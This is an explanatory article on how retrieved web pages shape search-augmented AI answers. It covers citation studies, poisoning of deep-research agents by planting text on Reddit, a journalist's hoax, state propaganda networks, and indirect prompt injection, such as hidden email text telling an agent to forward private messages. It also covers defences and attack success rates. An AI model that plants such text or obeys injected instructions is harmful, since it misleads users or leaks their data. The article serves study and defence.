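Anthropic summarises this as 11 percent better performance with 24 percent fewer input tokens. The 11 percent figure is the average gain in percentage points. The average improvement is about 25 percent relative to the starting scores.

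Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, using questions chosen to be hard, so filtering may help much less with an everyday question about a bridge. After weighting tokens by price, Anthropic found that filtering lowered costs for Sonnet but raised them for Opus. It notes that the cost depends on how much code the model has to write.

A filter can also remove information the model needs. If the program keeps only lines that contain "Alder Bridge", it will discard a line reading "The crossing reopens on March 1". The model would then give an outdated answer even though the search engine found the right page and the page was correct.

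### What enters the context and what comes back later

In the example without filtering, the developer receives a response made up of labelled blocks:

1. A text block in which Claude announces that it will look up when Shannon was born.
2. A search call, with an identification number and the query.
3. A result block with the same number. It gives the address and title of Wikipedia's article on Shannon, the date of the site's last update, and the retrieved content in encrypted form.
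4. Text blocks with the answer, in which Claude gives Shannon's birth date and birthplace and cites the article.

Anthropic's servers run the search after the second block and add the result to the context, then Claude continues writing. In the notation p(y | c; θ), c grows partway through the answer, while θ stays the same. The labels separate the retrieved text from the user's words, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore a command hidden in a page.

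The model can read the text in the encrypted content, but the developer can't. For Claude to use the results on later turns, the application has to send them back exactly as it received them. The servers then decrypt them and put them into the context again. If the encrypted content is missing or altered, the request fails. A notice that Claude read at the start of a chat can therefore keep affecting later answers without a new search.

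A failed search can be easy to miss because the servers still report that the request as a whole succeeded, and the error appears only inside the result block. A search that finds nothing returns an empty list and no error. According to Popular Science, users can easily see when an ordinary search engine finds nothing, but a chatbot may answer anyway, perhaps from its training data. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the servers may also pause partway through a long search and return what they have so far. If the application leaves out one of these partial responses when it continues, the work in it is lost.

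Developers can restrict which web pages enter the context. Anthropic lets them list either the sites Claude may use or the sites it may not, set an approximate location, and limit the number of searches. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains in a list. If the developer of Ana's assistant allowed only the council's website, a search could not bring in Ben's mistaken forum post or a correct report in the local newspaper.

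The companies differ in how much of this process they let a developer inspect. Anthropic shows the queries and, for basic searches, the encrypted results. Its fetch tool returns readable page text. OpenAI usually shows the queries and can supply the addresses of all the pages the model consulted, which often outnumber the citations. It also labels live sports, weather and finance feeds, which are not web pages. Google's example response includes the queries, some HTML for displaying search suggestions, and the addresses of the cited pages, but not the text that Gemini read.

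With dynamic filtering, Claude reads the output of its program instead of the result blocks, so even a complete set of blocks doesn't show what the model read. An investigator could find the council's page in the record and wrongly assume that all of its text had been in the context. Developers can also have Anthropic omit these blocks from the response.

### Deep-research agents

A standard assistant might run a few searches and answer within seconds, while a deep-research agent works for minutes and produces a long report with citations. Google's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists the agent's steps as planning, searching several sources, repeating the search, and writing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent writes queries, reads the results, looks for gaps in what it has found, and searches again. In Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a developer can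 review the plan before the search begins.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such design. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. It then creates sub-agents, each with its own context and part of the question. They search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these, decides whether to request more searches, and writes the report. It has instructions to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and sometimes more than ten for complex research.

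With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, this arrangement beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test. Multi-agent systems also use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and in a separate analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from reading more, which is also Anthropic's explanation.

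When an assistant reads more pages, more of them can influence the report, but there are also more steps at which a page's wording can be lost. A sub-agent might read that Alder Bridge is closed until March 1 and report only that it is closed. The lead agent never sees the notice, so it can't restore the date. Summaries can also weaken a page's influence, and Geng and colleagues gave this as the reason their research task had a small effect.

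Early versions of Anthropic's system wrote long, specific queries that returned few results, and they favored pages designed to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Human testers noticed the preference for low-quality pages, and the developers reduced it by adding advice about sources to the prompts. Two assistants with the same model and search engine can therefore read different pages if their system prompts differ.

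### What a citation can show

A citation links part of an answer to a page. Readers tend to assume that the page supports the statement and that the statement came from the page, but either assumption can be wrong.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the claims made there. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0 percent lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4 percent. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

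The true rate could be lower, because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites. If those sites supported all the doubtful claims in Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. But they compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page.

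*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an automatic checker called HallOumi to examine 3,474 of Google's Overviews on medical questions, and found that the cited text supported only 47.1 percent of the statements HallOumi could check. Xu and colleagues put the figure for health at 94.8 percent. The medical study tested statements against their own citations, which is stricter, and Xu's health sample contained only 74 Overviews, all from trending searches. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but it is too large to treat either figure as the general reliability of Google's citations.

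The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 1,609 short factual questions and found support for 67 percent of claims. The Decoder reported that the linked pages did not fully support 37 percent of the correct answers when Overviews ran on Gemini 2, and that this rose to 56 percent with Gemini 3, even though accuracy had improved. Google objected that the question set contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. That is a fair objection to the accuracy scores, but it matters less for whether a linked page supports an answer. When a correct answer includes information that the cited pages don't contain, that information must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's weights, a live data feed or a page that the model read without citing.

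Anthropic's Shannon example has a similar small gap. Claude's answer includes Shannon's birth date, April 30, 1916, and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted Wikipedia extract includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, because Anthropic limits these extracts to 150 characters. The rest of the retrieved text may well include the town. Claude could also have learned both facts in training, since many pages describe Shannon's life.

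Even if a cited page fully supports a claim, that does not prove the page caused the model to make it. The model might have written the same sentence without the page, and some systems choose citations only after writing the text. In Anthropic's research system, a separate agent receives the finished report and the documents and looks for places to add citations. Fortune (2025) described a Columbia University study in which AI search tools cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles and sometimes invented links.

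The lack of a citation also doesn't prove that a page had no effect on the answer. In the medical study, 20.8 percent of the statements in Overviews were factual but had no citation, and OpenAI's models often consult more pages than they cite. If Ana's assistant tells her that Alder Bridge is closed and links to the local newspaper, it may have taken this from the council's notice, Ben's forum post or her own earlier message.

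## How far retrieved pages change what assistants say

Suppose Ben wrongly posts on a public forum that the council will never reopen Alder Bridge, and his neighbours then ask a search-augmented assistant 200 questions about the bridge. For each question, the search may return his post, and the answer may cite it and may repeat his claim. These don't always happen together. For example, an assistant can cite the post for the date of the closure without repeating the claim.

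Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measure the three events separately. They write E for exposure, meaning that the search returns the page with the planted text, and M for a mention of the planted claim in the answer. The probability of a mention is then

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

If the search returns Ben's post for 60 of the 200 questions, Pr[E] is 30 percent. If 24 of those 60 answers repeat his claim, Pr[M | E] is 40 percent. Multiplying the two gives 12 percent, or 24 of the 200 answers. Reporting only the 40 percent would make the post look more than three times as influential as it was.

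The formula leaves out cases where the assistant makes the claim without having received the post. These add Pr[not E] × Pr[M | not E], which might not be zero for Ben's mistake, since other residents may have posted it too. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by promoting made-up products, services and places, so an agent could get the name only from the planted text. No report contained the name unless the agent had been exposed to that text.

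### One sentence on a page that anyone can edit

Zhang and colleagues tested what deep-research agents would report if somebody added a promotional sentence to a page that the public can write to, such as a Reddit thread. They used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each on one subject, such as antivirus software, Mexican restaurants near Austin or how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. Three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

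The researchers first ran the systems without interfering. User-generated content made up between 17 and 23 percent of the URLs that the searches returned, and more than half of it came from Reddit. Differently worded questions repeatedly returned the same pages. OmniThink, for instance, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners. The researchers could see only the citations from two commercial products. User-generated content made up 12.1 percent of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research, although OpenAI's agent may have read such pages without citing them.

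The attack itself was an emulation, and no real page changed. A program sat between each agent and the search engine, and whenever a search returned the chosen page, the program added the planted text to the result. If the search did not return the page, nothing happened. In the main test, the planted text was about 13 words long and followed a search snippet of about 25 words. These are the results for a single altered page, in percent:

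| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Report cited the page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Report mentioned the name, given exposure | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The range in the last row, 38 to 51 percent, is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name when the search had returned the altered snippet, according to the paper's introduction and detailed results. The abstract instead describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Across all reports, one altered page got the invented name into 22 to 37 percent. The abstract also gives citation rates of 30 to 53 percent for poisoning an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums. In the detailed results, that range is also a mention rate for cases where the search returned altered text, and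 it comes from a test with three altered pages.

That test gave the agents full Reddit threads instead of snippets. The planted text was longer, about 130 words, but made up at most 4 percent of everything the agent retrieved. Reports still mentioned the invented name in 52.5 percent of exposed runs for Co-STORM, 40.6 percent for STORM and 29.7 percent for OmniThink. Across all runs, the rates were 18.8, 30.7 and 18.3 percent. The paper compares the exposed-run rates with those for one altered snippet and finds little or no decline. Three altered snippets are a fairer comparison, and the exposed-run rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than those. Surrounding the planted text with a thousand words of genuine discussion therefore reduced its effect, but not by much.

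The differences between the systems come partly from how they select text. Co-STORM copies every snippet it receives into its notes, so it cited the altered page every time the search returned that page. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which sometimes excluded the planted sentence.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already attempting this kind of manipulation there. The researchers responded with a further test on 460 questions, adapted from Reddit posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them. This time the planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM's searches returned the text in 99 runs, and 97 reports cited it. The compound was named in 46 reports, which is 10 percent of all runs and 46 percent of those where the search returned the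 text. The researchers describe this as the agent recommending the compound, but they counted reports that named it. In their published example, the report says some users switched to the compound and got better results, which is weaker than a recommendation but could still lead a reader to look for it.

These rates may not hold for current commercial products. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than today's leading models, and the researchers did not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agents because that would have required putting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They also did not test whether moderators would delete such a comment before a search engine indexed it. The test was conservative in one respect, because the planted text always came at the end of the page's content, where the software is most likely to cut it off.

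### What it costs to keep such pages out

The simplest defence is to block sites that the public can write to. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, and the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the system did not search for replacements. They say blocking makes reports worse, but the measured loss was small. An automatic grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that neither measure captures what readers lose when first-hand accounts disappear. This is plausible, especially for a question about how hard it is to cancel a contract, but the study doesn't demonstrate it. Blocking by domain also misses smaller, unlisted forums.

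Another option is to have a language model inspect each retrieved text before the agent uses it. Inspecting only user-generated content would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and inspecting everything would add 33 to 61 percent. The researchers calculated these increases but did not test how much planted text the inspection would catch.

They did test a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words that score high on this measure. The planted sentences read smoothly and scored lower than genuine Reddit comments, so a filter that removed surprising text would have removed the real comments first. Even when reversed to flag the least surprising text, the filter was poor at telling planted sentences from real comments. The three versions scored between 0.62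 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Checking the finished report did not help either. Reports with the invented name were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the cluster were to each other. This comparison was bound to make the attack look hard to detect, since two reports on one question are usually similar. Still, it shows that most of the report stays the same, so a reader or program looking for something out of place would have little to notice.

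### The hot-dog champion

The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar on the live web in February 2026, using a harmless claim about himself. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Some of the other names on the list were made up, and the rest belonged to real reporters who had given permission.

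Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely claimed he was a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The speed suggests that the assistants retrieved the article rather than learned the claim in training. Claude's search may not have returned the page, or the model may have received the page and rejected the claim. Germain would have seen the same result either way.

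Germain had picked a subject with almost no competition, so any assistant that looked for hot-dog-eating technology journalists would find his page and little else. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line. Germain also invented a group of hula-hooping traffic police officers. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview described two of them, with their names and cities.

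Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the assistant she was trying to influence kept naming him as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages contained his version by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If he is right, an article exposing a hoax can reinforce it when the software picks up the claim but not the correction. But Notopoulos also published later and on a different site, and the companies already knew about the trick, so her failure doesn't show which factor was responsible.

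Businesses have stronger reasons than Germain to try this. Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation for writing or placing pages so that AI systems will retrieve and repeat them, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in ordinary search results. Earlier research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that an authoritative tone, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. Germain told Scientific American about a study of requests for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

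Fraudsters and governments have also used the method. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's search assistant repeated a made-up story spread by a coordinated group in June 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports in nine days. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm working under subcontracts from the Israeli government. The number of reports indicates the effort involved, but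 doesn't establish whether any chatbot repeated them.

### Ordinary news questions

Stories like these come to light because the manipulation worked, so they can't show how often pages mislead assistants in normal use. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested assistants more broadly in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Between February 9 and 22, 2026, they asked six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News stories, in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent, GPT-5 85.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini 69.0 percent. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average.

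The researchers then switched off web search for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent. So retrieved pages had a large and almost entirely beneficial effect on the answers.

When the models got something wrong, the cause was usually the page they had found or failed to find, even though nobody had planted any pages. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8 percent came from searches that returned nothing useful, and another 32.7 percent came from pages on the right subject that gave different details. For example, one Hindi question asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the models found English-language pages that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered from those.

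All other errors, such as misreading a page or overriding it with the model's own beliefs, made up 426 of the 12,600 answers, about 3 percent. Three language models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on only 54.5 percent of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. However, the gap between search failures and reading failures is large enough that it would remain even if many errors were mislabelled.

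All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the results towards English pages.

### Testing assistants with state propaganda

A BBC story usually has accurate coverage elsewhere on the web. False stories spread by governments are a harder test, because somebody has worked to put the wrong version online. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, took 15 such stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other was a leading question that assumed it had. For example, after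 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, the leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

The test put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots debunked the monastery story. Meta AI did less well on a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

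The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also compared these tools with ordinary lists of links, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the lists of links, and AI summaries failed more often. This standard is lenient to both the AI tools and the lists. For example, a list passes if it contains one accurate link, even if the user opens a different one.

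Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that some of the answers marked as failures contained helpful context. Rarity affects how many people see these falsehoods, but not how an assistant responds when someone asks. The test covered only 15 stories, so another selection would probably change the percentages. Google has since updated several of the answers, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

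NPR noticed that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. The sites may have misled the model. It's also possible that both the citations and the failures happened on stories for which the search found little else.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, then looked up the cited sites in a database of credibility ratings. Sites with low ratings made up 0.7 percent of Perplexity's rated citations, 1.1 percent of Qwen Chat's, 2.0 percent of GPT-5's and 2.3 percent of GPT-4o's. The share was highest for GPT-4o for claims about the war in Ukraine, at 4.6 percent.

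Even if disinformation sites make up a small share of an assistant's citations, they can affect many conversations. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per chat, and 15 percent of its chats included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity averaged 6 sources, and 3.5 percent of its chats included one. We can't tell from a citation alone whether the assistant accepted the page's claim, because it may have linked to a propaganda site to reject it.

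### The dispute over the Pravda network

About three-quarters of the disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine that Vykopal and colleagues found were Russian propaganda outlets, including sites called News Pravda. The News Pravda sites belong to a network that has caused a long argument about whether governments can influence chatbots by flooding the web. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

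For an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. It asked about each story in three styles, labelled innocent, leading and malign, which gave 450 answers. All ten chatbots repeated some of the falsehoods, and seven cited Pravda articles directly (infoDOCKET, 2025). McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-authored the audit, later summarised the result as about one false answer in three. In *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, Sadeghi (2026) argues that the network published millions of articles to reach the models themselves, a tactic that others call grooming.

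Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. On April 22, 2025, they ran their own test, entering each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

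The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five copied specific claims from Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. All 34 Pravda citations appeared in the 320 answers to the first ten prompts, which were narrow. The 96 answers to the three broad prompts contained none, though about eight would be expected if the citations had been spread evenly. This suggests that the explanation is right but does not prove it, because there were only three broad prompts and repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent.

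The two headline figures, one in three and one in twenty, measure different things because the studies used different prompts, chatbots and rules for what counts as repeating a claim. News outlets had also covered NewsGuard's audit seven weeks before the second test, which gave the companies time to fix the answers NewsGuard had criticised.

The explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a data void explains why a search returns a bad page and grooming explains why somebody put it there. A network that publishes on subjects no newspaper covers will succeed mainly in voids, whether or not its operators intended that. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. But their results count against a stronger version of the grooming theory, in which the number of articles lets the network succeed even on subjects that the mainstream press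 covers well.

A later working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR, which reported the finding, also cites separate work by Wack and others that found fact-checks can improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. In NewsGuard tests described by Lawfare, every leading chatbot except DeepSeek identified the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, as a Russian atrocity. The same systems did worse on events with little credible reporting.

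### What makes a page influential

A page's influence depends first on whether searches return it for many different wordings of a question. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, this happened most with subjects that people discuss at length on public forums, such as dating apps and cancelling subscriptions. It almost never happened with supplements for weight loss or muscle building, perhaps because other kinds of site dominate those results. Altering three pages instead of one raised exposure to between 66 and 88 percent. Past search results are an imperfect guide to exposure. OmniThink had found the same video for all 11 vacuum-cleaner questions, but the paper lists no exposed runs for that cluster when the researchers altered a single page, and doesn't explain why.

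Other pages affect both whether the search returns a page and whether the assistant repeats what it says. If the council has published nothing about Alder Bridge, Ben's forum post may be the best match for any question about it. A clear notice from the council would push the post down the results and contradict it whenever the search returned both. If the chance of the search returning his post fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the chance of the assistant then repeating his mistake fell from 40 to 10 percent, the share of answers containing the mistake would drop from 12 to 2 percent.

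The claim also has to seem believable for its subject. When STORM's searches returned planted text about an invented roadside-assistance company, every report mentioned the company, but no report mentioned an invented cryptocurrency under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was more sceptical about an unknown currency than about a local towing service. Each result comes from a small number of runs, but Co-STORM and OmniThink also mentioned the company more often than the cryptocurrency.

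Models may also cite fewer low-rated sites when they do more work before answering. Vykopal and colleagues found that such sites made up 0.4 percent of GPT-5's citations when it used its slower "thinking" mode and 2.2 percent when it did not. Judging from their overall averages, only about one answer in ten used this mode. If ChatGPT chose when to use it, the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways.

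The wording of a user's question can also lead a model to accept a false claim. Suzgun and colleagues took real news events and changed one detail in the question, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The right response was to reject the premise, and one of the six answer options let the model say it lacked enough information. Grok 4 answered 70 percent of these questions correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46 percent and GPT-5 19 percent, although all three had scored at least 88 percent on the unaltered questions. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time.

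Those scores look much worse than the chatbots' results in NPR's test, where half of the questions also assumed something false. Some of the models were older, and the two studies scored answers differently. Another difference is that NPR's falsehoods had circulated widely enough for fact-checkers to write about them, so a search could return a correction. The researchers had just made up the altered details, and no page on the web had corrected them.

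## When retrieved text is followed as an instruction

Ben's forum post about Alder Bridge misleads the model if the model treats it as true. Suppose a local taxi firm instead puts a line on its website telling AI systems to recommend the firm to anyone who needs to cross the river. Because the line makes no factual claim, it affects an answer only if the model follows it as an instruction.

A model can use retrieved text as evidence about what is true while still doing what the user asked, but the text works as an instruction if it changes the task. A prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as an instruction even though the user did not give it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for commands that arrive in retrieved content. Most earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person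 typing into the chat. The paper demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat that an attacker without access to the user's chat can put commands where an application is likely to fetch them.

Following an instruction in retrieved text can do more harm when the assistant is an agent that can act as well as answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward private messages to the attacker. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing who uses an agent. Deleting the email later removes its text from the context but doesn't bring the messages back. A planted instruction can also outlast the conversation if the assistant saves it to memory.

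### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved page as one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each part begins, but the same weights process all of them. An ordinary transformer has no separate channel for commands, whereas a database can take a command and its data separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains.

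The model learns how to treat the markers during training, when developers reward it for following the user and for ignoring commands in search results. An application can stop a web page from forging the markers, but it can't guarantee that the model will act on them correctly. In the notation used earlier, the markers change p(y | c; θ) but don't reduce the probability of obeying the page to zero.

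In Du and colleagues' experiment, commands to remember a falsehood worked, which suggests that commands and evidence can be hard to separate even on plain factual questions. A command can also be useful evidence. The taxi firm's line shows that somebody is trying to influence AI systems, and an assistant can tell the user so without recommending the firm.

### Recipes, citation requests and borrowed authority

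OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes indirect attacks as malicious instructions that try to redirect an agent "beyond the user's request". Comparing a command with what the user wanted is a better way to decide whether an assistant should ignore it than looking at the command's grammar.

A recipe page may tell the reader to preheat the oven, but that instruction is meant for a cook. If Ana asks an assistant for the recipe, it should include the instruction in its answer. If the assistant also controls her oven, turning it on would go beyond her request. It would be right to turn it on if she had asked the assistant to get dinner started. The page is the same in each case, so a filter that checks only the page can't determine whether the assistant should follow the instruction.

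Some web pages include a request that AI models cite them. The request does little harm, but if an assistant cites a page because of it, rather than because the page supports the answer, that is a mild prompt injection. Comparing many answers with and without the request in the context would show how much it changes the page's citation rate. If the rate were 55 percent with the request and 40 percent without it, the request would account for the 15-point difference.

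Users can also authorize an assistant to follow the instructions in a document. Suppose Ana gives her assistant the council's guide to claiming travel costs during the bridge closure and asks it to follow the steps. The assistant has to take instructions from the guide to help her. Her permission covers a step like submitting a copy of her bus tickets, but not one like sending her medical records to a stranger. A step that involves uploading her identification to a contractor's website is harder to judge, because the site could belong to a real council contractor or to a criminal imitating one. The assistant should ask her before it goes ahead.

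### Defences before and after reading

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. In a typical ranking, the system prompt comes above the user, and retrieved text has no authority of its own. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also rewards them for completing legitimate tasks. Without that reward, a model could learn to resist attacks by ignoring every document, including Ana's guide.

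Models seem to learn this ranking better for typed text than for retrieved text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79 percent of indirect attacks. Those rates equal about 1 and 21 failures per 10,000 attempts, although the two tests use different attacks.

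Another of OpenAI's tests distinguishes reading instructions from following them. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as telling it to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

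Applications can help the model by clearly labeling outside text and by filtering it. Anthropic uses what it calls prompt injection probes to inspect search and other tool results before the model acts on them and to flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Such a filter has to let through recipes, manuals and articles about prompt injection, even though they all contain commands.

Limiting what an agent may do after it reads retrieved text can prevent harm even when the model follows an injected instruction. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past a check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions. If each check missed one attack in ten, and the misses were independent, one attack in a hundred would get past both. The share would be higher if attacks with harmless-looking text also tended to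 request harmless-looking actions.

A simpler limit is to have the agent ask the user first. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must get approval, for example before some purchases. In simulated workplaces, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. These tasks relied on ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so the figures don't measure resistance to injection. The policy is also text in the context, and the model may fail to follow it. A block in the surrounding software applies whether or not the model follows the policy, but it can also stop work the user wanted done.

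### How often attacks succeed

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent chance q of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks is 0.21 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 3 percent over 15 attempts and 34 percent over 200. Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. A useful test therefore reports both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

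The table gives results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in early September 2026. Both companies released newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which may perform differently. "Safeguards" here means protections specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that worked | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | 0.1% | 1.0% |
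| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | On | Not given | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Unknown | Not given | 9.2% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Probes | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Off or probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | Off | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |
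| Browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

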